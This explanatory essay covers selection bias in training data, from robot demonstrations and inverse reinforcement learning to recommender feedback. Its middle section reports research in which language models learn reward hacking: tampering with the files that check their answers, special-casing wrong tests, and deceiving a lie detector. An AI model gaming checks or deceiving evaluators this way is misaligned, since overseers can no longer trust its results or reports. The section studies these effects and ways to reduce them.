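Failing to notice an option leaves the same gap in the data as failing to record the times it was chosen. Suppose the shopper sees both bags and prefers the cheap one by two points. In 100 trips, the shopper buys the cheap bag 88 times and the flashy one 12 times. If the shop loses every receipt for the cheap bag, the log will contain 12 purchases, all flashy. If the shopper never notices the cheap bag, the log will contain 100 purchases, also all flashy. In the maximum-entropy model, removing an option always gives the same proportions as deleting every record of it being chosen, because the other options keep their relative odds.

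Lost receipts are like unseen options, except that they reduce the number of records. Anyone who knows that the shopper made 100 trips can tell from the count that 88 receipts are lost. When an option is out of sight, the person chooses something else, so the log still looks complete.

The difference is greatest for people who choose precisely. Suppose a shopper always buys the better of two bags, which is the cheap one. If the shop lost the receipts for the cheap bag, the shopper would leave no receipts. If the cheap bag was out of sight, the shopper would leave 100 receipts for the flashy one. The remedies also differ. Somebody might find the lost receipts, but a shopper who never considered the cheap bag left no receipts that show whether they prefer it. The only way to learn that is to point out the cheap bag and see which one they buy.

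### What failed demonstrations are worth

People who teach robots by demonstration usually steer the robot's arm by remote control, and they sometimes drop things. Developers have mostly trained on the successes alone. This is a reasonable form of success conditioning if they keep every success, but the failures may show which features of the successes matter. If a robot sees only successful coffee deliveries, all fast and with the cup upright, it can't learn from them whether speed or the cup's angle is important. A fast delivery with a tilted cup that ends in a spill would suggest that the angle matters.

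Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse reinforcement learning from failure*, were early to use this information. They extended the maximum-entropy method so that the learned behaviour would resemble the successes and differ from the failures. In tests on simulated and real robots, their method learned faster and generalised better than the standard one, especially when there were few successes. But most of a failed episode may be worth copying, because someone who spills coffee was usually trying to do the same thing as someone who doesn't.

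*How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata, 2026) shows in a small experiment that the result of training a robot depends heavily on which failures it learns from. A person tried to lift a cube with a simulated arm, using a 3D mouse to control it, and the researchers kept 50 successful and 50 failed attempts. They trained ACT, a standard imitation model that predicts the next stretch of movement from camera images and the arm's position.

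Their own version gives each demonstration a short list of adjustable numbers that influence what the network attends to. Training increases the difference between the attention patterns for successes and failures. When the robot faces a new cube, it finds the successful demonstration with the most similar first image and uses that demonstration's numbers. This is close to outcome-conditioned learning, since the robot learns from both outcomes and is then conditioned on success.

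| Training data | ACT: cubes lifted | New version: cubes lifted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 successes | 71.0% | 74.2% |
| 50 successes, 50 failures | 71.6% | 77.8% |
| 50 successes, 10 random failures | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| 50 successes, the 10 failures most like successes | 74.2% | 79.4% |
| 50 successes, 10 failures of middling likeness | 76.0% | 78.6% |
| 50 successes, the 10 failures least like successes | 70.4% | 71.8% |

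Adding the failed examples to ordinary imitation made almost no difference, although they then made up half of all the examples. Adding them to the new version raised the success rate by 3.6 points. The adjustable numbers contributed another 3.2 points without any failed examples.

The near misses seem to be the most useful. Miyamoto and colleagues suggest that comparing a success with a very similar failure reveals the small differences that decide the outcome. The evidence is fairly weak, because they tested only one simulated task and the results typically varied by two to seven points between training runs. The gap between near misses and middling failures is well within that range, but the least similar failures did worse than both, as their explanation predicts.

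### Choosing among the successes

Even if every demonstration in a collection succeeds, training on some of them can make a robot perform worse. One person may lift a cube with a clumsy grip that happens to hold, and a robot that copies the grip less exactly will drop it. *Curation* means choosing which demonstrations to train on, so it is a selection rule that a developer sets deliberately.

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that selecting demonstrations by common measures of quality sometimes gave worse training data than picking at random. The researchers instead estimate how each demonstration affects the robot's performance. They train a policy on all the demonstrations, run it a number of times, and score each run as 1 for a success or −1 for a failure. An *influence function* then estimates how giving one demonstration slightly more weight in training would change the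 probability of the actions the robot took. A demonstration gets credit for making the actions in successful runs more likely, and loses credit for doing so in failed ones.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 60% of its runs, and giving one demonstration extra weight raises the log-probability of the robot's actions by 3 units in the average success and 5 in the average failure. The demonstration's score is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.2, so the developer should drop it even though the demonstration itself succeeded. Agia and colleagues kept only the best-scoring demonstrations and matched the best existing results on RoboMimic, a set of simulated tasks, with less than a third of the data.

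This kind of selection is safer than letting staff submit their favourite calls, because the criterion is the outcome the developer wants. But the scores are estimates of how small changes would affect one particular policy, and they depend on the runs used to test it. A demonstration of handling a rare situation may get no credit if that situation never comes up in testing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis that includes this work, suggests that the scores could be made less noisy and notes that it is still hard to explain why a policy trained only on expert demonstrations would do badly.

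*Quality over Quantity* (2026) replaces the test runs with a small set of model demonstrations. It scores each recorded action by how much that action helps the robot predict the most relevant action in the set, then adds up the scores in each episode to decide whether to keep the whole episode. This avoids running the robot, but the results again depend on what someone chose to show. If all the model demonstrations show the cube being gripped from above, good examples of gripping it from the side may score badly.

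A developer can also keep every demonstration and estimate how good each person is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) models each person as acting on the true reward plus a personal bias, with a personal level of precision. The method estimates all of these together and gives more weight to the more precise people. Nobody has to label the experts, but the method can't identify a bias that everybody shares. If every demonstrator avoids motorways because the recordings come from learner drivers, adding that dislike to the true reward fits the data as well as adding it to each personal bias. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that more than one reward can fit equally well.

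### When the log lacks what the demonstrator saw

The remaining problem is missing data within a demonstration. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, Mai, Low and colleagues (2019) studied taxi routes in which the location signal sometimes drops out, so a taxi may appear at one junction and next at another several streets away. Their method calculates the total probability of getting from the first junction to the second by any route, by solving a set of linear equations instead of listing the routes. On real taxi data, this worked better than ignoring the gaps or filling them with a sample of possible routes. The method doesn't model why the signal dropped out, so it can't use the gap itself as a clue to the route.

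Missing information is harder to notice when it was never in the log. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to the rest. The log leaves out blood pressure, so among 100 patients whose records look alike, 25 get A and 75 get B. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning will infer that B is better and that the doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time. A hospital that always gave B as a result would treat 25 of the 100 patients wrongly.

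The log can't show whether the doctors were careless or knew something that wasn't recorded. Benac and colleagues therefore assume that the doctors were acting almost optimally, and ask how much missing information that would require. Their method first finds the single reward that best explains all the decisions from the recorded facts, and keeps it fixed. It then adjusts this reward separately for each episode, such as by adding a bonus for treatment A when the records look a certain way, using the smallest adjustments that make the decisions look close to optimal. Each adjustment counts once per episode, however many decisions it affects, because a single missing fact can explain many decisions.

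The adjustments were sensible in size when the researchers knew what was missing. In a simulated navigation task, the average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined a single left or right turn, 1.1 when the same fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when each turn had its own hidden fact. In a cancer simulator, the average adjustment rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition.

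They also applied the method to intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure.

| What the method could see | Decisions matched without adjustments | Decisions matched with adjustments | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and uninformative measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Time and all 14 measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

Adding measurements with little information about the decisions barely changed the size, while adding useful ones reduced it by more than half. So the number seems to reflect how much relevant information is missing, not just how many columns the log has.

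Benac and colleagues compare their match of around 90% with 50 to 60% for earlier methods. Their figure is less impressive than it looks because they fit their adjustments to the same decisions the adjustments are meant to explain, and a large enough adjustment could explain any decision. The sizes of the adjustments also have no natural unit, so they are useful mainly for comparing versions of the same log under the same settings.

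The result depends above all on trusting the doctors. If two doctors treat identical patients differently out of habit, the method will find an adjustment for that too, and it will look the same as an adjustment for a missing blood-pressure reading. An adjustment of size 5.63 with every measurement included could mean that doctors saw things at the bedside that nobody wrote down, or that they disagreed with one another. Finding out which would require asking them or recording more of what they see.

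## What passes through when language models are trained on filtered outputs?

A language model can write thousands of attempts at a task overnight, whereas a person may need days to record fifty robot demonstrations. Developers can therefore discard the attempts that fail a check and still have enough left to *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further. Researchers call this procedure *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) had a model write 16 solutions to each maths problem and kept those with the right final answer. For computer programs, the check is usually a set of tests. The model that writes the attempts is called the teacher, and it can be the same model as the student, which is the one being trained, or a stronger one.

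### The case for filtering

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) measured the filter's effect by training a model, GLM-4.6, on its own attempts at long programming tasks, with and without filtering. The researchers built the tasks from linked sequences of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) in real software projects. GLM-4.6 also judged the attempts, scoring them from 0 to 1 by comparing the resulting code with what the projects' developers had written. The model had up to three chances to revise its work, and the researchers filtered out anything that still scored below 0.8.

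| Benchmark | Before training | Trained without the filter | Trained with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (fixing software bugs) | 0.608 | 0.090 | 0.618 |
| Toolathlon (using software tools) | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
| DS-1000 (data-science code) | 0.522 | 0.322 | 0.544 |
| τ²-bench (retail customer service) | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.169 |
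| Average | 0.405 | 0.205 | 0.421 |

Unfiltered training halved the original model's average score, while filtered training raised it slightly, so the filter helped here mainly by preventing damage. The small gain comes entirely from SciCode. Without that benchmark, the filtered average would be 0.485, just below the original 0.491.

The collapse is surprising in theory, because a model that copied all of its own attempts exactly would not change. The researchers attribute the collapse to noise in the raw attempts. In practice, fine-tuning is far from exact, especially on long attempts like these, and the result suggests that its errors do much more harm when the training data includes bad examples.

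The choice of tasks matters too. In the main experiment, training GLM-4.6 on 239 attempts at linked changes raised its average over six benchmarks from 0.441 to 0.475, while training on 2,786 attempts at single, unconnected changes lowered the average to 0.315.

### Good steps in failed attempts

A filter that accepts or rejects whole attempts discards the good steps in failed attempts. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures from a public collection of about 25,000 attempts to fix software bugs, 61% of which had failed. They had another language model, the critic, label every step as good, unnecessary or harmful, without telling it which attempts had succeeded. The critic labelled only 7% of the steps in failed attempts as harmful, compared with 4% in successful ones.

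The researchers then trained a student on both groups, but did not train it to produce the harmful steps in the failures. Those steps stayed in its context for what came next, so the student could learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it.

| Training data | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failures | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successes | 30.9% |
| Both, with every step | 28.5% |
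| Both, without the harmful steps in failures | 32.2% |

The most surprising result is in the second row, where training on failures alone gave the student about nine-tenths of the improvement that training on successes did. This is presumably because the student mostly needed to learn how to search through files, run tests and edit code, which failed attempts also show.

By comparison, skipping the harmful steps added little. The new method beat ordinary filtering by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). With seven tries at each bug, both students fixed 45.8% of the bugs at least once, so the extra data seems to have made the student trained on it more consistent without widening the range of bugs it could fix.

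When the researchers labelled 444 steps by hand, the critic agreed with them 59% of the time and caught only 28% of the harmful steps, so the true share of harmful steps is probably well above 7%. Using its labels on the successful attempts as well lowered the result to 29.4%.

For each maths problem, Deng and colleagues join one or more wrong solutions to a correct one, with a short prompt to reconsider after each mistake. The student model therefore learns to write the mistakes as well as the correction. A small Llama model trained on 15,000 of these examples averaged 34.0% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 27.9% when trained on the same correct solutions alone. With 100,000 examples, the gain was about three percentage points. Wrong solutions with different mistakes helped more than those that repeated the same mistake.

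### Hard tasks that drop out

Both methods still need some successes, and Deng and colleagues exclude any problem that their teacher never solved. In one large set of maths problems, the teacher nearly always solved about 40% and nearly always failed on about 18%.

Suppose a developer collects ten attempts at every task and keeps the successful ones. A task that the model solves half the time will supply five examples on average. One that it solves 1% of the time will supply 0.1 on average, with about a 90% chance of supplying none. This resembles the problem with red router lights, which were common in real calls but rare in successful ones. The remaining examples aren't misleading, but few of them cover the tasks that the student most needs to practice.

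*DART-Math* (2024) found this pattern in a popular training set built by filtering solutions to problems of five difficulty levels. The hardest level originally had the most problems, but more than half of them were missing from the filtered set, and the rest supplied only 10.5% of its solutions. The models in the study could solve hard problems when given enough attempts, finding a correct answer to more than 99% of a sample of test problems.

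The obvious remedy is to make more attempts at harder problems. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an example schedule in which every problem gets two attempts, those still unsolved get ten more, and those that remain get another hundred. If the model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, the chance of getting at least one correct example rises from 10% with ten attempts to 68% with the schedule's maximum of 112.

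But extra attempts are risky if the model can pass the check without doing the task. Suppose the model cheats this way on 1% of its attempts at any task. On a task it solves honestly half the time, about 2% of the passing attempts will be cheats. On a task it solves honestly 1% of the time, half of the passing attempts will be cheats.

### A small share of cheating

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment for studying what happens when such attempts get through. A model must combine a few numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target, such as making 57 from 6, 10, 83 and 96. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the code that checks the answer. The model can edit both files, so it can pass by solving the problem or by tampering with the problem or the check.

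Passing the check earns the proxy reward. The true reward depends on whether the answer solves the original problem, which a computer can verify exactly. Reward hacking here means earning the proxy reward without earning the true reward. On most realistic tasks, the true reward is impractical to measure every time, so researchers can't count hacks as precisely.

The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 attempts. The model sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. They kept the 15,599 attempts that earned the proxy reward, as a developer without access to the true reward would. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were hacks. The filter couldn't have removed any of them, because a hack by definition earns the proxy reward.

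They then fine-tuned eight small open models on the kept attempts, and the models almost never cheated. Next, they trained the models with reinforcement learning on 4,000 new problems. The models tried many answers, and training made the ones that earned the proxy reward more likely. Several models began to cheat within 100 training steps. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on 96% of problems when it always chose its most probable output, and on 85% when it sampled its outputs at random.

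Without the fine-tuning, only two of the eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The other six, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, got better at the actual task. So the examples seem to have taught the models a habit that was too rare to notice until later training rewarded it.

Training a model on only its passing attempts can make rare cheating common, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a model cheats in 1.2% of its attempts and always passes when it does, but passes only half the time when it is honest. Each round of imitating its own passing attempts doubles the odds of cheating, so after ten rounds it will cheat 93% of the time. If its honest attempts passed 95% of the time, it would cheat only 2% of the time after ten rounds. Reinforcement learning uses a different procedure but also tends to increase cheating when cheating passes more often.

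This fits some of the results. The Qwen3 models took longer to start cheating, and Khalifa and colleagues suggest that these models may have had more training in mathematics. But cheating also replaced honest work that had been succeeding. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B solved fewer of the original problems as they learned to cheat.

Three models largely did not learn to cheat from the same examples. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, and the cheating rates of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. The researchers suggest that differences in the models' earlier training explain this, but they didn't test it.

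They tested whether some models had resisted only because their training data contained too few hacks. They trained three small models on sets of 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. More hacks led to earlier cheating in all three. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models that had resisted, eventually cheated about 80% of the time whichever set it was trained on. The other two levelled off at 19% and 40% with the 5% set, and at about 45 to 52% with the 10% and 20% sets.

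Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the proportion of hacks matters. Their test alone can't show this, because in a set of fixed size the number of hacks rises with the proportion. Comparing it with the first experiment helps separate the two. Llama-3.2-3B did not learn to hack from 15,599 examples that included about 190 hacks, but it did from 2,000 examples that included 100. The smaller set had fewer hacks, but also far fewer honest attempts.

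The models also cheated on other programming problems. The researchers showed them some of the tests for each problem and examined the solutions that passed those tests. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of these solutions that cheated rose from 4% before any training to 41% after both stages. For Qwen3-8B, it reached 17%. Another language model labelled the solutions, and its labels had moderate to substantial agreement with human labels. The cheating took a different form from that in the training examples, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than a single trick.

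The best remedy was to filter on the true reward. The researchers removed every hack from the training set and repeated the rest of the procedure with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than with any other remedy. Instructions not to tamper with the check also reduced cheating, but they badly damaged honest performance, which fell to zero under the strictest version. Penalising detected cheating during reinforcement learning worked better and let honest performance recover.

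Filtering on the true reward is easy here because the task is arithmetic. Elsewhere, developers usually have to rely on a detector, and the filter lets through whatever the detector misses, as Ward, Hu and colleagues found in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026).

### Honest answers can still teach cheating

Filtering with a perfect detector might not stop a model from learning to cheat either. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) trained a model only on attempts with honest answers, and it cheated more often afterwards.

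They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems together with a few tests, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the model could pass them all only by making a special exception. The experiment had three steps:

1. They generated attempts with an instruction that encouraged the model to pass the tests by any means. It cheated in 28% of them.
2. They removed the cheats. For each problem, they made ten attempts and picked an honest one if there was one. A language model did the first check, and the researchers then inspected the results by hand, which caught two or three cheats that the first check had missed. This left 146 examples.
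3. They removed the encouraging instruction from the examples and trained GPT-4o-mini on what was left.

When tested on new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than before training. When the instruction stayed in place during training, cheating fell, as one would expect from training on honest answers. So the increase depended on changing the prompt.

The filter checked only the answers, but the attempts also contained the reasoning behind them. Half of the kept attempts mentioned the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. Some included reasoning about making an exception for the wrong test, followed by a correct program. Most of the kept attempts looked more innocent, and in a random sample of ten, the researchers judged seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

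Removing the prompt makes the log inaccurate. A help-desk manager would create the same problem by telling staff to close calls by any means, keeping only the calls they handled honestly, and then erasing the instruction from the records. Trainees would see colleagues worrying about closing calls quickly and conclude that this worry was normal.

Exact imitation would still have produced no cheating, because none of the examples cheats. The result therefore depends on the model learning some parts of an example better than others. Suppose, using partly invented numbers, that under the encouraging prompt 60 of 100 attempts dwell on the tests, and 28 of those 60 cheat. Filtering out the cheating leaves 72 attempts, of which 32, or 44%, dwell on the tests. Suppose also that the model would normally dwell on the tests in 10% of attempts and cheat in half of those, for a cheating rate of 5%. If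 training raises the 10% to 44% but only lowers the share of those attempts that cheat from a half to a quarter, the cheating rate rises to 11%.

### The dispute over the explanation

Azarbal and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. Turner argues that training strengthens the thinking that led to a rewarded answer, as well as the answer itself. A commenter on their post objected that training favours the easiest way to produce the same words, which need not be the thinking that originally produced them. Another commenter suggested that the model's habits of reasoning were easier to change than its tendency to act consistently with its reasoning.

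An alternative explanation is subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. This works mainly when both models start from the same base model, so the researchers tested it by training other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest attempts. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more cheating than leaving it in. Subliminal learning can't easily explain that difference, although it may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

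The drop in the two GPT-4.1 models also fits the explanation based on reasoning. If a model's reasoning already mentions cheating most of the time, the examples can't make that much more common, but they can still train the model to answer honestly.

Some readers doubted that the data were clean. The researchers replied that they had read many of the examples themselves and had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed. Others thought the filter might have removed the problems where cheating was most tempting, leaving a set in which talk about cheating was mostly harmless. Making ten attempts per problem reduces this concern, because even a tempting problem will often yield at least one honest attempt.

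The most informative test would be to remove the reasoning and train on the answers alone. If cheating still rose, the reasoning couldn't be the whole explanation. Azarbal and colleagues agreed the test would be valuable but hadn't run it. They also don't think this mechanism explains why leading commercial models cheat today.

Their result is consistent with the successful repair in Countdown-Code. Khalifa and colleagues didn't encourage their teacher to cheat and then hide the instruction, so removing the dishonest attempts left examples of a model trying to solve the problem. Filtering on the true reward can work well when the recorded prompt is the one that produced the attempts.

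### Changing the prompt in the other direction

If removing encouragement to cheat makes a model worse, adding it after the answers are generated might make the model better. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025), by a larger team that included the same three researchers, tested this. The team generated answers with a neutral prompt or one that discourages bad behaviour, scored them as usual, and then trained the model as if the prompt had been more permissive. A bad answer that scores well then teaches the model to give such answers when the prompt allows them, while a good answer that scores well teaches it to behave well even when it has permission not to.

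In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each request, and the researchers trained it on the one that scored best on a measure that was easy to game, such as the use of certain keywords. When they used the same prompt for generation and training, the model learned to game such measures more, whether the prompt encouraged gaming, discouraged it or was neutral. When the training prompt was more permissive than the generation prompt, the model gamed them less than before training. A general invitation to overfit the criteria reduced gaming more than a description of the specific trick did, so developers may not need to predict exactly how a model will cheat.

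Another experiment used a lie detector that detected 70% of lies. The scoring system gave undetected lies higher scores than the truth, so ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to deceive. Changing the prompt reduced deception without changing the scores. The 2026 conference version of the paper reports that the method also prevents models from learning to flatter users or overwrite the code that evaluates them.

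Khalifa and colleagues got a similar result with *inoculation prompting*, in which the model receives a permissive prompt during both generation and training. Their model cheated almost every time while the prompt was present and almost never after they removed it. But its honest performance fell early in training and only partly recovered.

Changing the prompt also has drawbacks. In the lie-detector experiment, only a quarter of the answers were deceptive at the start, but the researchers put an instruction to lie in the prompt for every answer during training. A model can learn from this to give instructions less weight, and the researchers found that it did follow them somewhat less well. The method also helps less when the scores are already accurate. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while training with the changed prompt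 reduced it only to 6.0%.

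## What do ratings, clicks and thumbs reveal when most people stay silent?

Rating an answer is voluntary, and most users don't do it. Developers learn what people like from the few who click, rate or press a thumbs-up, and those few may differ from the rest. Code can be evaluated without this gap, because a test suite can check every program that a language model writes.

Three things have to happen before an opinion reaches the log. The system has to show the item, which is called *exposure*. The user has to notice it, which depends largely on its *position*. Then the user has to decide to respond, which is *self-selection*. The chance of recording an opinion is the product of the three:

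chance of being shown × chance of being noticed once shown × chance of a response once noticed

Suppose a film service shows 1,000 people a list with a comedy at the top and a documentary at the bottom. 80% of them notice the comedy and half of those click on it, so it gets 400 clicks. Only 20% notice the documentary, but 70% of those click on it, so it gets 140. The comedy appears nearly three times as popular, although people who noticed the documentary were more likely to click on it than people who noticed the comedy were to click on that. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, point out that watching histories show only which of the films on offer people prefer, not how much they like each one.

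Exposure and position are the easier problems when the operator controls them. If the service records what it showed and where, and made those choices using only facts in the log, the opinions lost in these two steps are missing at random. Self-selection is harder because people's opinions often affect whether they respond, so the gaps depend on the missing opinions themselves. On many services, users also control part of their own exposure by choosing what to watch.

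### A bad predictor with a good score

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) shows how self-selection can mislead a developer, using an example adapted from Steck. In the example, horror fans would give every horror film five stars and every romance one star. Romance fans would do the opposite, and both groups would give dramas three stars, but people mostly rate the films they like.

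As an invented example, suppose there are 100 fans of each kind and one film of each genre. Half of the five-star opinions are logged, along with a quarter of the three-star opinions and 5% of the one-star opinions. One predictor matches people's tastes but rates their favourites one star too low. The other predicts five stars for horror and romance for everyone.

| True opinion | People who hold it | Ratings in the log | First predictor | Second predictor |
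|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 stars | 200 | 100 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 stars | 200 | 50 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 star | 200 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| **Average error, all opinions** | | | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| **Average error, logged ratings** | | | 0.63 | 0.25 |

The second predictor would recommend romances to horror fans, but it has the smaller error on the logged ratings because people rarely rate the films they hate. Holding back some of the ratings as a test set, the usual safeguard, doesn't help because the test set has the same gaps.

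Schnabel and colleagues produced the same reversal with a film dataset for which they knew every rating. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, favouring high ones as real users do. They then compared two sets of predictions. The first predicted five stars for some films whose true rating was one, and the second predicted five stars for the same number of films whose true rating was four. Across all ratings, the first set had an average error of 0.102 stars and the second 0.026. Measured only on the revealed ratings, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the first set's error appeared about sixteen times smaller when it was actually about four times larger.

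### Songs that people didn't choose to rate

Measuring self-selection directly requires ratings that people would not have given on their own. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, collected such ratings in August and September 2006 from users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. They gave each volunteer 30-second clips of ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000 and asked them to rate each song from one to five stars. They then compared these ratings with those the same people had given while listening normally.

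*Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2020) reports that five-star ratings make up 24.6% of this dataset's ratings for songs that users chose to rate, but only 2.6% of its ratings for random songs.

Marlin and colleagues also asked people how often they rate songs that they love, hate or feel neutral about. Separately, they used 400 of the volunteers to estimate how likely a rating of each value was to be in the log. The table shows the two scales side by side.

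| Opinion of the song | Say they rate such songs "very often" | Estimated chance that the rating is in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Hate (1 star) | 78% | 1.4% |
| Don't like (2 stars) | 64% | 1.1% |
| Neutral (3 stars) | 37% | 2.7% |
| Like (4 stars) | 73% | 6.3% |
| Love (5 stars) | 94% | 22.5% |

People say they rate hated songs almost as often as loved ones, but a five-star opinion is 16 times as likely to appear in the log as a one-star opinion. The most likely reason is that people seldom heard songs they hated, because LaunchCast used their ratings to decide what to play. The survey question was about songs that people hear, whereas the chance that an opinion is logged also depends on whether the person heard the song. Some people may also have misjudged their own habits.

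People might simply be harsher when they rate an unfamiliar song from a short clip. About 1,700 ratings were for songs that the same person had already rated in normal use, and the two ratings agreed well. This agreement is some evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people already knew these songs and had chosen to rate them.

On these figures, a missing rating is only weak evidence that a listener wouldn't give a song five stars. A random song has a 2.6% chance of being a five-star song for a given listener. The chance rises to about 25% if the listener has rated it, but falls only to about 2.1% if not, because listeners leave nearly all songs unrated, including most of those they love. Weak evidence can still add up over a large catalogue. *Training and Testing of Recommender Systems on Data Missing not at Random* (Steck, 2010) found that accounting for missing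 ratings improves the short list of items a system recommends.

Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, used the Yahoo data to test whether selection changes which model a developer would pick. They trained several models on self-chosen ratings (the dataset has about 250,000) and tested them on both self-chosen and random songs. A model that ignored the reasons for missing ratings predicted best on self-chosen songs. On random songs, it predicted less accurately than two models that allowed the chance of a song being rated to depend on the rating's value. The random songs are the more relevant test because a recommender has to predict opinions of songs that people haven't rated, but most developers don't have such a test.

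Modelling the missing ratings helped most when the researchers already knew the chances in the table's last column. With those chances fixed, Marlin and colleagues cut the average error on randomly chosen songs from 1.21 stars to 0.71. When the model had to learn the chances along with people's tastes, it improved much less, even with strong hints, and tended to treat almost every missing rating as two stars.

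Other services may have different biases. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011) explain in *Recommender Systems* that rating a song was the only way to influence what LaunchCast played, so listeners had a reason to rate songs they loved or hated, but little reason to rate others. On YouTube, about 90% of ratings were five stars. If people gave only five-star ratings, a model that always predicted five stars would have no error on the log, even if every unrated item deserved one star.

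### Recommenders that learn from their own logs

A recommender's choices determine which opinions it can learn from next. Suppose a radio service plays each of 100 new songs to five listeners, all of whom respond, and then drops any song that fewer than half of them liked. Suppose every song would please 60% of the audience. By chance, about 32 of the songs will please two or fewer of their five listeners, and the service will drop them.

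| | Songs | Liked in the first five plays | Liked after many more plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 68 | 72% | close to 60% |
| Dropped | 32 | 34% | no more plays |

The songs are equally good, but the service keeps playing the ones it overrated and drops the ones it underrated. It soon corrects the high estimates, but it never corrects the low ones because it no longer plays those songs. A year later, the log shows that the kept songs please 60% of listeners and the dropped ones pleased 34%, so a reader may wrongly conclude that the service chose well.

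The usual remedy is to keep playing a few songs at random, but Jadidinejad and colleagues note that users are unlikely to tolerate many irrelevant recommendations. That also makes the loop hard to study on a live service, since the natural comparison is a version that recommends at random. Much of the evidence therefore comes from simulations. In one from 2018 by Chaney and colleagues, as described by Jadidinejad and colleagues, training the system on its own logs led similar users to interact with the same items, so they behaved more alike than they would have with random recommendations. Similarly, the image generators converged on a few kinds of picture after repeated training on users' choices.

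The loop also favours new recommenders that resemble the old one. Suppose a few hits account for 90% of the plays in a music service's log because the service promoted them, but would account for only half if it promoted every song equally. One new recommender predicts people's reactions correctly on 80% of hit plays and 30% of other plays. A second is right on 70% of hit plays and 60% of the others. The first scores higher on the log, with 75% against 69%, but with equal promotion it would score lower, with 55% against 65%. In experiments on four datasets, Jadidinejad and colleagues found that a very small minority of heavily promoted items could hide or reverse the differences between recommenders on all the other items.

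The same bias can affect simulated users, which developers sometimes build from logged ratings to test a recommender without bothering real people. Huang and colleagues point out that if people mostly rate what they like, the simulated users will be too easy to please. They found that recommenders trained on such simulated users performed worse.

### Who presses the thumbs

Unlike the LaunchCast log, which contained too many good ratings, chat assistant logs may contain too many bad ones. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, say that people respond when something delights them or, far more often, when something goes wrong. They report that typically between 0.5% and 5% of conversations get any feedback, and cite industry surveys in which negative feedback is 1.5 to 6 times as common as positive. In one deployment they cite, 34% of the feedback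 was positive, while a corrected estimate put the share of good answers at 83%.

The people in a log can differ from other users even before anyone decides whether to give feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares two public collections of conversations. The first comes from a website where people went to compare models, and they often asked odd or poorly defined questions. The second comes from a chatbot that people used for everyday tasks, with free access in exchange for sharing their conversations. These conversations were longer and contained more complex instructions.

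Even when people respond, their feedback may be a poor guide to what they think. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an AI interviewer asked people about a conversation they had just had with a chatbot. The scores they gave were much more lenient than their interview answers, and the two were only weakly correlated.

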